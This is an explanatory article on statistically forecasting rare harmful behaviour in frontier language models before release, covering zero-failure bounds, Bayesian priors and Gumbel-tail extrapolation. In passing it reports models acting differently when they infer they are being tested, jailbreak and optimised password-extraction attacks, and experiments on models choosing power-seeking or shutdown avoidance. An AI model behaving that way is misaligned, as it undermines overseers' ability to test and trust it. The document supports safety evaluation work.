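# Forecasting rare dangerous behaviour in frontier AI models before release

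## Rare failures, deployment scale and the case for forecasting

Forecasting rare dangerous behaviour means estimating, before a developer releases an AI model, how often the model will do a specific harmful thing once the public is using it. The forecasts concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, chiefly the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Most work on the subject dates from 2024 or later, but the mathematics is older. It comes largely from engineers and insurers, who have long had to estimate the risk of floods and structural failures that appear in few records or none.

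Forecasts are necessary because developers test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while users send it millions or billions after release. A failure that occurs once in a million responses will almost certainly not appear in testing, but it will occur every day in a popular product.

### Responses as random draws

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The software can instead always take the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding, but chat products generally sample at random. The same question can therefore get different answers. A model that refuses a dangerous request usually has a high probability of refusing it, but it could still comply on another attempt.

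In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared testing models with one response per request and with many. They gave five small open-weight models with safety training 313 harmful requests from a public benchmark, none of them disguised to get round a model's refusals. With one greedy response per request, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 randomly sampled responses per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share of requests that produced a harmful answer rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

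To count failures, a tester must first define the behaviour, which in this literature means a named kind of response described precisely enough that someone can mark each response yes or no. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use working instructions for making chlorine gas as their running example. Nobody can read a million responses, so testers use a grader, a program that decides whether each response shows the behaviour. The grader is usually another language model with written instructions. The behaviour rate is the share of responses that the grader flags. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, fix the wording of each grader's instructions before release and caution that the rates they report are outputs of these procedures, which may be imperfect. For agents, models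 that carry out long tasks with software tools, the unit counted is often a whole run.

A behaviour rate reflects chance in both the model's responses and the queries it receives. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a single sampled response to it shows the behaviour. Because nobody knows in advance what users will type, testers treat queries as draws from a query distribution, the population of inputs from which test or deployment queries come. The behaviour rate is the average elicitation probability over that population.

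A behaviour rate means little unless we know which prompts it covers. Suppose one message in 100,000 asks for dangerous instructions and the model complies with one such request in ten. The behaviour rate is then 10% among dangerous requests and one in a million among all messages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) treat the probability as a property of the model and the prompt distribution together. They estimated how often models produce runaway, extremely long outputs on artificially generated prompts. The estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution, and they warned against reading them as rates in real use.

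The same issue arises with ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly on the first measure even when the data don't show which is better on the second.

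### Two formulas

If a behaviour occurs at rate p, the expected number of failures over n queries is np. If the queries are independent draws, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, because each response avoids the behaviour with probability 1 − p and all n avoid it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Jones and colleagues call this chance the aggregate risk. When the elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ of the individual queries are known, the aggregate risk is one minus the product of the terms (1 − pᵢ).

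For a behaviour rate of one in a million the formulas give:

| Queries (n) | Expected failures (np) | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | practically 100% |

The expected number of failures and the chance of at least one are nearly equal when np is far below one, but they diverge as np grows. Angell and colleagues equate them in a footnote about a million queries, each with a one-in-a-million probability of failure, but in that case the expected count is one and the chance of any failure is only 63%. A developer would want the expected count for a steady nuisance, such as false statements about what the model has done, but the chance of at least one failure is the better guide when a single occurrence would be a disaster.

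The expected count is np whether or not failures are independent, but the second formula requires independence. Users can break that assumption, for instance by sharing a jailbreak (a prompt worded to get round a model's refusals) that thousands of others copy. Failures then cluster, so a day with none becomes more likely even if the average number of failures stays the same.

In mid-2025 people sent ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a summary of *How People Use ChatGPT* by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025). OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports growth on every continent and a 50% rise in users' daily messages over their first six months, so the total is probably higher now. Even at the 2025 volume, a behaviour that occurs in one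 in a million messages would occur about 2,500 times a day, or once every 35 seconds.

If a model fails on one in a million queries, a test of 1,000 queries drawn from the same population has a 99.9% chance of showing no failure. If the rate were one in a billion, that chance would be 99.9999%, so the tester could not tell the two models apart. Yet in deployment the first would fail 2,500 times a day and the second two or three times. Even a test of a million queries would miss the one-in-a-million behaviour 37% of the time. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers of the work by Jones and colleagues, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails in thousands of test attempts but succeeds after a million in deployment.

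A grader's mistakes also add up over many responses. In the experiment with 10,000 responses per request, a grader that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would by itself have produced at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of the requests. Olmo's figure was only 17.9%, so the grader wrongly flagged at most about two in 100,000 of Olmo's responses, if its mistakes fell evenly across requests. It may have erred more often on Llama's wording, so some of the rise to 74.0% could come from the grader. To measure very rare behaviours, a tester needs a grader that makes mistakes less often than those behaviours occur.

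### What developers already test

Most of the safety evaluations that developers run before release serve purposes other than estimating how often a model fails. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI developers, lists three common methods. Benchmarks score models on standard tasks, usually automatically, so that testers can repeat them and compare models. In red-teaming, people or other models act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. Controlled trials compare people who have access to the model with people who don't.

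The taxonomy also sorts evaluations by aim. A maximal capability evaluation is meant to find the upper limit of a dangerous ability. Testers usually run it after the model has learned to follow instructions but before anyone adds safety guardrails, and they may use further training, elaborate prompts and extra software to elicit the ability. Testers run a safeguard evaluation once the guardrails are in place, and repeat it when the guardrails change or the model gains a new tool. An uplift study measures how much the model adds to what a person could already do. For example, one group might attempt steps of a pathogen-synthesis protocol with the model and another with only web search. The difference between the groups' results indicates the added risk.

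A developer can do all of this well and still not know how often the released model will misbehave. Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, give three reasons. The test suites may not cover the full range of real use. Testers choose prompts for being difficult or adversarial, so the results do not represent ordinary traffic. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and act differently. Red-teaming is unrepresentative by design, because it moves away from typical queries to look for prompts that make the model fail. Eshra and colleagues observe that it reveals where and how a model fails, but not how probable failure is. Some faults may also appear only in real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests this of agents that rely on outdated information.

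### Frequency, capability and harm

How often a model does something, whether it can do it at all, and how much damage follows are separate questions that discussions of model safety often confuse. A model with all the knowledge needed to make a nerve agent might refuse all but one request in a million, while another might comply every time but get the chemistry wrong. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) tested traits such as risk aversion and a habit of answering beyond one's knowledge, and reports that systems with similar capabilities performed differently, in predictable ways, because their propensities differed.

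Dangerous responses also differ in how much harm they could do. The basic chemistry of chlorine gas is on the warning labels of household bleach, so a response that repeats it adds little danger, while a single response that fills a real gap in a weapons project could add a great deal. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary code of practice that covers the most advanced models, follows the EU's AI Act in treating risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the code requires providers to consider a model's propensities and affordances (roughly, what its surroundings allow it to do) as well as its capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) likewise puts the evaluation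 of systems and the assessment of their downstream impact under separate headings.

### Three kinds of forecast

In this field, "forecast" refers to several activities that fail in different ways. For some forecasts, testers collect a sample of responses, grade them, and calculate or extrapolate a rate. Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the riskiest test queries, and Williams and colleagues have an unreleased model respond to real past conversations. The developer can check such an estimate directly by running the same grader on real traffic after release.

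A risk model is an explicit chain of steps from a model's behaviour to a harm in the world, with a probability or quantity at each step. For a biological weapon, the chain might run from a malicious user's request, through a useful answer and successful laboratory work, to a release and its casualties. The EU code asks companies for risk modelling and model evaluation as separate measures, as Jan and Charbel note in *A call for better risk modelling*. A rate estimated from a sample can supply the number for one step. The other steps need evidence from elsewhere, and there have been few catastrophes to check the overall estimate against.

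The remaining kind is judgement, in which experts, practised forecasters or language models consider the evidence and state a probability without a fixed formula. In its chapter, the European Commission asks companies to estimate when they will have a model in a higher risk tier than any they have built. It allows judgement in these estimates, which may be probability distributions and may draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts. Judgement also often fills gaps in risk models, so a figure that looks calculated can rest largely on opinion.

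### The argument in five premises

Under the EU code, a company identifies the risks of a model, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and, if they are not, adds safeguards and starts again. It must go through this process at least once before it puts the model on the market. A forecast of rare behaviour would naturally enter at the analysis and bear on the decision about acceptability. The case for letting such forecasts help decide a release, in Europe or elsewhere, needs five premises:

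1. Testers can estimate tail probabilities, the chances of very rare events, from a sample they can afford.
2. The test matches the deployment. Its inputs resemble what users will send, the model acts in the test as it will in use, and the grader marks the behaviour correctly in both.
3. Analysts can convert a behaviour rate into an amount of harm, or into a probability of serious harm.
4. There is a threshold, a stated limit beyond which the harm or its probability is too great.
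5. Developers act on the answer, even when that means delaying, restricting or cancelling a release.

Only premise 1 is entirely statistical. Mathematicians can prove results about it under stated assumptions, and experimenters can check it by comparing a small sample's estimate with the count from a much larger one. Premise 2 is a factual claim on which the statistics depend. Jones and colleagues assume part of it when they set the test and deployment distributions equal, and no number of test queries can establish that users will keep asking the same things. Statistical methods can measure a mismatch once real traffic is available, but that is late for a release decision.

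Premise 3 depends on facts outside the model: who sends the dangerous request, what they can do with the answer, and which defences they face. Premise 4 is a value judgement about how much risk to accept, who should benefit and who may be harmed. Premise 5 is about the behaviour of companies that compete with one another and lose money when they wait.

The full argument needs all five premises, but a developer can make more modest use of an estimate with fewer. It can compare a new model's behaviour rate with its predecessor's without converting the rate into harm, and it can decide which fault to fix first without a threshold. Errors in the early premises, however, carry through to the conclusion. In the simplest case the expected harm is n × p × h, where h is the average harm per failure, so an estimate of p that is ten times too low makes the expected harm ten times too low, no matter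 how carefully the developer worked out h or chose the threshold.

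## What a test with no failures can show

A clean result, meaning no failures among n sampled queries, limits how high the behaviour rate can plausibly be, but it can't show that the model never fails. Premise 1, that testers can estimate tail probabilities from a sample of feasible size, depends first on how tight that limit is.

### The rule of three

If a model fails each independent trial with probability p, it passes all n trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This probability falls as p rises, and it reaches 5% when (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

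If an event hasn't occurred in n trials, the upper 95% confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n, a shortcut known as the "rule of three". Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication, for instance, can't rule out a rate of 3%.

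The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, fewer than one in twenty tests of this size would show no failures. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. Calculating that probability would also require an assumption about which rates were likely before the test. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/n.

For a product that handles a billion conversations a day, the rule gives:

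| Clean trials | Upper 95% bound on the rate | Failures a day at that bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 100 |
| 3 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A model can therefore complete a million test conversations without a failure and still fail 3,000 times a day in deployment. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten million takes 30 million clean conversations. To show that the expected number of failures in a deployment is at most one, a tester needs about three times as many clean trials as the deployment has queries.

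A model also has to be much safer than the bound to have a good chance of passing. A model that fails on average once in ten million queries has a 95% chance of failing at least once in a 30-million-query test. To have a 95% chance of passing, its failure rate would have to be about one in 600 million. An imperfect grader loosens the bound. If the grader catches only half of all failures, a clean test limits the rate of detected failures to 3/n, so the true rate could be as high as 6/n. The bound also assumes independent trials, so it can be too low if failures cluster.

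A large company could probably pay to run 30 million test queries if the responses were short, since that is about 1% of the messages people sent ChatGPT each day in mid-2025. To rule out a failure rate of one in ten billion, it would need 30 billion queries without a failure, or twelve days of that traffic. For agents whose runs last hours, even a million trials may be too many.

### When a few failures appear

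The textbook confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. With no failures, the observed rate and the estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval contains only zero, as if the tester were certain that the model never fails. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) makes this point about clinical studies, where researchers often see no serious side effects.

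Exact intervals avoid the problem by using the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible number of failures. In the Clopper–Pearson version, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the observed count or fewer would have a 2.5% probability. The lower limit is the rate at which the observed count or more would have that probability. One failure in a million trials gives an interval from 0.025 to 5.6 per million, with the upper limit more than 200 times the lower. A tester who sees a single failure therefore knows that the behaviour exists but very little about how often it occurs. Ten failures in a million trials give a narrower interval, from 4.8 to 18.4 per million, with the upper limit less than four times the lower.

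Adding bounds together can also overstate the risk. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule of three because its pessimism compounds when analysts combine several probabilities. Suppose a million conversations contain none of ten unwanted behaviours. The rule gives each behaviour a bound of three per million, and these bounds add up to 30 per million. But the combined rate also has a bound of three per million, because none of the million conversations contains any of the ten behaviours.

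### What a prior can add

A Bayesian analysis gives probabilities for the possible failure rates. The analyst starts with a prior, a distribution that expresses how plausible each rate was before the test, and updates it with the results. If n trials produce no failures, a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives a 95% upper bound of almost exactly 3/n. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way to express ignorance, has more weight near zero and gives about 1.9/n. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts between supposedly neutral priors as a reason for analysts to put what they know into the prior.

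The choice of prior matters because a test with no failures barely distinguishes one small failure rate from another. If an analyst initially considers rates of one in a million and one in a billion equally likely, a million queries without a failure raise the probability of the lower rate to only 73%.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that an observer who knows nothing about a system's reliability beforehand and sees it run for some period without failure should expect a 50:50 chance that it will run that long again. Such an observer needs to see a billion hours without failure to reach a median time to failure of a billion hours. Prior belief in the system's reliability can shorten the test, but someone who wants a median of a million hours and will test for only a thousand must essentially believe before the test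 that the system is that reliable.

By the same reasoning, an observer with a uniform prior who had seen a million clean test conversations with a chat model would put the chance of a billion clean conversations in use at about 0.1%. That figure depends on the prior, which gives almost no weight to the possibility that the model never fails. An analyst with good reason to take that possibility seriously would get a much higher probability, but the reason would have to come from outside the test.

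### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers faced this problem in aircraft control software long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about 10 billion hours, so testers running one unit would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a failure. With 10,000 units the wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate the failure rate well.

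They also examined two ways to shorten testing. In the first, testers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. For one program with real debugging data, the fitted trend implied that testers would have to remove 23 bugs, and that finding the last one alone would take 340,000 years. In the second, three teams write the same program separately, and the system takes a majority vote of the outputs. If each version failed on one input in a million and the failures were independent, the combined system would fail on about three in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. A developer who puts a safety filter on a language model and multiplies the two failure rates is also assuming that the failures are independent.

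Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 1.32 years. Language models fit this exception only in part. Developers can run many copies in parallel, but users send billions of inputs a day, and each test response needs grading.

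Littlewood and Strigini found that debugging a command and control system brought diminishing returns. Testing it nearly twelve times as long raised its estimated mean time to failure less than fourfold. Testers tend to find the faults that cause the most frequent failures first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which testing can rule out only with another long run without failures.

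The best-known version of the argument is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study in which Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars must drive to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

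That calculation assumes no deaths. Kalra and Paddock calculated that testers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate a fatality rate to within 20%, which at the human rate would take 8.8 billion miles and 400 years. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a test with an 80% chance of demonstrating it would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. More common events require far fewer miles. People have 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 1.6 million crash-free miles would be enough to show that the cars' crash rate is no higher, and the fleet could drive them in a month.

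The infeasibility argument is therefore about very low rates, and it also applies to language models. A developer can measure a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 responses by counting, but counting isn't feasible when a behaviour is so dangerous that even one occurrence in a trillion responses would be too many.

### Replies to the infeasibility argument

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, responded to the RAND calculation with conservative Bayesian inference. Their assessor needs to supply only part of a prior, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at or below some engineering goal. The method then uses whichever prior fits that statement and gives the least support to the safety claim. After a test with no failures, this prior puts all the remaining doubt just above the claimed bound, where an unsafe system is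 hardest to tell from a safe one.

Write θ for the prior confidence, ε for the engineering goal and p for the bound to be demonstrated. After n clean trials, the assessor's confidence that the rate is no higher than p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In Zhao and colleagues' example, the goal is a self-driving car 100 times safer than human drivers, and the claim is that it is at least as safe as they are. An assessor who was 90% confident before testing that the car met the goal would need 69 million miles without a death to support the claim, instead of 275 million, but one who was only 10% confident would need 476 million. For a language model with a goal of one failure in 100 million queries and a claim of one in a million, the same formula gives about 750,000 queries without a failure at 90% prior confidence and 5.2 million at 10%, compared with 3 million under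 the rule of three.

So prior evidence can shorten the test by three quarters, but only if it is strong. Even then, no number of failure-free trials can support a bound below the engineering goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the initial confidence might come from a simple safety mechanism, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by conventional means. Language models have few equivalents. The filters around them are often learned models too, and it is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a failure rate of one in 100 million.

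Updates require further testing. Suppose a car has passed its 69 million miles and the company then releases a new version. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs about 19 million further miles. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than the 69 million the old version needed, because 80% confidence that the new version is no worse is a weaker starting point than 90% confidence that the car meets the goal. AI developers often retrain and adjust their models, sometimes because a test found a failure, and each change raises the same problem.

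Even a conservative analysis of failure data can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found this for logs that record that a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a real danger.

A developer might also cite its record of safe models, but this is weak evidence that the next one will be safe. Littlewood and Strigini show that after n successes in n attempts, an observer who started from ignorance should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is 86% after five safe models. Mathematical proofs can help with small, well-understood programs, but they apply to a formal description of the system, and nobody has a complete formal description of a harmful answer. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that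 even all these kinds of evidence combined fall well short of the most demanding requirements. They suggested designing the surrounding system so that safety doesn't depend on one piece of software being extremely reliable.

Kalra and Paddock recommended simulation, accelerated testing and pilot studies, with regulations that change as evidence comes in. Salako and Muhammad describe a related proposal for staged deployment, in which each period of safe operation supports a somewhat larger next stage. The stages grow slowly if nothing is known about the failure rate at the start. For a 95% chance that the next stage has no failure, it can be only about 5% as large as all the failure-free use so far.

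### Getting more from each query

The rule of three counts each query as a pass or a fail, and it assumes that testers draw queries in the same proportions as users send them. Testers can instead record more than a pass or a fail for each query, or draw queries in different proportions.

Recording only a pass or fail discards most of the information a query could provide. A model that refuses a request with probability 0.9 will usually pass a single trial, and so will one that refuses with probability 0.999999. If testers instead estimate each query's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the dangerous behaviour, they can see which queries are closest to causing a failure even if none did in testing. The pattern in these probabilities may indicate how likely the worst query in a much larger deployment would be to produce the behaviour.

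Testers can also oversample the messages most likely to cause failures and then correct for how rare those messages are. Suppose again that one message in 100,000 asks for dangerous instructions, and that the model never gives them unasked. If it refuses all 3,000 such requests in a test, the rule of three bounds its failure rate among them at one in 1,000, and therefore at one in 100 million among all messages. Ordinary sampling would take 300 million clean queries to reach the same bound. The smaller test supports this bound only if the tester knows how common the dangerous requests are and hasn't overlooked another kind of message that makes the model fail.

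## Extrapolating from the riskiest test queries

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published a method that forecasts rare failures from elicitation probabilities. They measure how quickly the highest of these probabilities rise as a test set grows, and assume that they keep rising in the same way up to the size of a deployment. If they do, a few hundred queries can be enough to forecast failures so rare that the rule of three would require millions.

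### From probabilities to a line

The method has four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test queries.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the survival probability S of each, meaning the share of all possible queries that would score higher. By a common convention the i-th highest of m scores gets i/(m + 1), so the top score in a test of 1,000 counts as roughly a one-in-a-thousand event.
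4. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, to those ten points by least squares, and extend it to rarer queries.

The score rises with p and has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a probability, which must stay between 0 and 1. A p of one in a million gives a score of −2.6, one in 10,000 gives −2.2, and 0.9 gives 2.3.

To forecast for n queries, the tester finds the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives −log n = aψ + b, and therefore

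ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative, because fewer queries reach higher scores, so ψ(n) rises with n. (The formula printed in the paper has −b where this one has +b, apparently a slip. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, an independent analysis of the method, give the version above.) Converting the score back to a probability gives

−log p(n) = e^(b/a) · n^(1/a).

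This is a power law. Each time n grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor.

### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 queries and finds that the riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. In base-10 logarithms, −log p is 6 at the first point and 4 at the second, so it shrinks by a third when the number of queries grows tenfold. (For simplicity the line here goes through two points instead of ten.) Extending it gives:

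| Queries (n) | −log₁₀ p | Forecast worst-query risk | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.0001 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.002 | 1.3% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 0.017 | 12% |
| 1 million | 1.19 | 0.065 | 74% |
| 1 billion | 0.35 | 0.45 | practically 100% |

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, or roughly how well the most effective jailbreak in the deployment works. The last column gives the aggregate risk from the first section, averaged over possible deployments and calculated by applying the same line at every level of rarity. It is much higher than the worst-query risk because thousands of moderately risky queries contribute to it. Jones and colleagues also found in their data that aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour. They calculate aggregate risk by simulation,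 drawing ordinary queries from the test results and the rarest ones from the fitted line.

The line also gives the behaviour frequency, the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold. In the example, one query in 2.6 million has at least a 10% chance of producing the behaviour, and one in 2.4 billion has at least a 50% chance. This differs from the behaviour rate, which is a share of responses. The behaviour frequency counts only queries that produce the behaviour fairly reliably, such as a jailbreak that someone could reuse.

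### Why the tail might be straight

The justification comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample and how they grow with its size. Its central result, the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, is that under fairly general conditions the distribution of a large sample's maximum approaches one of only three types, whatever distribution the individual values came from.

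One of the three is the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value no higher than x is exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)), where μ sets the location and β the spread. When x is large, the inner exponential is tiny, and the probability of exceeding x is close to e^(−(x−μ)/β). The logarithm of this expression is −(x − μ)/β, a straight line in x with slope −1/β. This is why Jones and colleagues call their approach the Gumbel-tail method.

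They argue for the Gumbel type in particular by analogy with training. When developers train a language model, the logarithm of its error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of the computing power they use. Searching through n queries for the riskiest one is also a kind of optimisation, so the logarithm of −log p might fall linearly with log n. They offer this analogy as intuition, and it provides little support beyond that.

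The theorem also doesn't guarantee the straight tail that a forecaster needs. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions belong to the Gumbel type, but their tails are not straight on this plot. In a bell curve, one value in 100 lies more than 2.33 standard deviations above the mean and one in 1,000 lies more than 3.09 above it. A line through those two points puts the one-in-a-billion value at 7.7 standard deviations, but the true figure is 6.0. For a tail of this kind, the line is fairly accurate over the next factor of ten, and then its predictions become increasingly too high. For a tail heavier than exponential, they become increasingly too low.

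### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues first tested the method on misuse. They chose ten chemical and nine biological topics and had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained only to be helpful, write 100,000 queries on each. Each query was meant to draw out one piece of dangerous information without containing it. They divided the queries into small test sets of 100 to 1,000 and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that simulated deployment, then compared the forecast from each small set with the result in the larger one. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions.

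The log-normal method, used for comparison, fits a bell curve to all the test scores, so it extrapolates from typical queries as well as the riskiest. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
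| Misuse: aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst-query risk | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: behaviour frequency | 1.05 | 4.10 |

The Gumbel-tail method has the lowest error in every row, but an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is still a factor of 50. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of worst-query forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth. If the two figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Anthropic's summary gives a figure of 86% within a factor of ten, but only for one setting, forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. Increasing the test set from 100 to 1,000 queries cut the average error by 0.68 for the Gumbel-tail method and by only 0.08 for the log-normal.

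For safety, underestimating risk is worse than overestimating it. The Gumbel-tail method underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, and the log-normal method did so 72% of the time. Jones and colleagues treat 50% as unbiased. But their forecast is the level of risk that one query in n exceeds, and the riskiest of n queries would exceed even a perfect forecast of that level 63% of the time. The Gumbel-tail method's 34% therefore indicates a fairly strong tendency to overestimate.

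The behaviour-frequency forecasts are closest to what a developer wants, because Jones and colleagues made them only when no test query had crossed the threshold. Averaging the forecasts from many test sets roughly halved the error, from 0.80 to 0.38. A developer with one test set can't do that, but the drop shows how much of the error came from which queries happened to be in the test set.

The second group of experiments concerned misaligned actions. The queries were about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to its product, covering 21 fields of work and 15 tones of voice. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown, or copying itself or important information elsewhere. Errors averaged over all questions were very small, but they were larger in the cases that matter, where no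 test prompt had made the misaligned option the more likely one. In those cases, the Gumbel-tail error was 0.19 and the log-normal error was 0.28. The two methods did about equally well on scores averaged over sets of ten questions. Jones and colleagues caution that a model's choice between two written options may not match its behaviour when prompts are more open-ended.

They also used the forecasts to decide whether to spend a red-teaming budget on many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. Following the forecasts led to the better option in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was more often better. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. This use only requires ranking the options, so the forecasts can still be useful with errors that would make an absolute estimate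 unusable.

### Whether the test has reached the tail

The line is useful only if the ten riskiest test queries already follow the same pattern as the riskiest deployment queries. Schwarzer and Niekum checked this using prompts marked as toxic in the million real ChatGPT conversations described in *WildChat* (2024). They scored each prompt by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

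In one case they fitted the line to the riskiest of 250 prompts, and their forecast for the worst of 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. They chose that case to illustrate a large error, but the extrapolation was only about eightfold, far shorter than any real release would need. The result shows that forecasts can't be relied on to over-predict risk, as they did in Anthropic's experiments. The models are small and the behaviour is mild, however, so forecasts for frontier models may not fail in the same way.

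A test set can also lack a kind of query that is rare but appears in deployment. When those queries have little in common with the rest, the ten highest scores in the test carry no information about them, so fitting a better curve to those scores wouldn't help. Schwarzer and Niekum reproduced this problem on a small scale by giving a model a password to keep secret and attacking it mostly with moderately difficult prompts, plus a few (0.32%) that an algorithm had optimised against the model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised attack, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecast was too low.

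Their remedy is to fine-tune the model so that the forecast from a small set of prompts matches the results on a larger one. In the password game, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords. With a gentler form of the training, the error on the toxic prompts fell by a factor of 3.2. But in an early version without safeguards, the forecast error shrank because the model got worse, with its highest chance of leaking the password rising from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The training also covered only kinds of attack that the researchers already had examples of, which leaves out the kinds that nobody has thought of.

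### Whether ten points are enough

A line fitted to only ten points is imprecise. In the worked example, suppose the tester had, by chance, estimated the one-in-a-thousand probability as half an order of magnitude lower or higher than 10⁻⁴. The forecast worst-query risk at 100,000 queries would then be 0.003 or 0.064 instead of 0.017. The forecast frequency of queries with at least an even chance of failure would be one in 2.5 trillion or one in 36 million. In a deployment of a billion queries, there would almost certainly be no such queries under the first forecast and about 28 under the second.

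Schwarzer and Niekum calculated how large this noise is when the tail is perfectly straight, so that noise is the only source of error. When extrapolating about 20-fold from ten points, the typical (root-mean-square) error is equivalent to misjudging the size of the deployment by a factor of 25. No comparable method that uses only the ten highest scores could reduce that below a factor of about ten.

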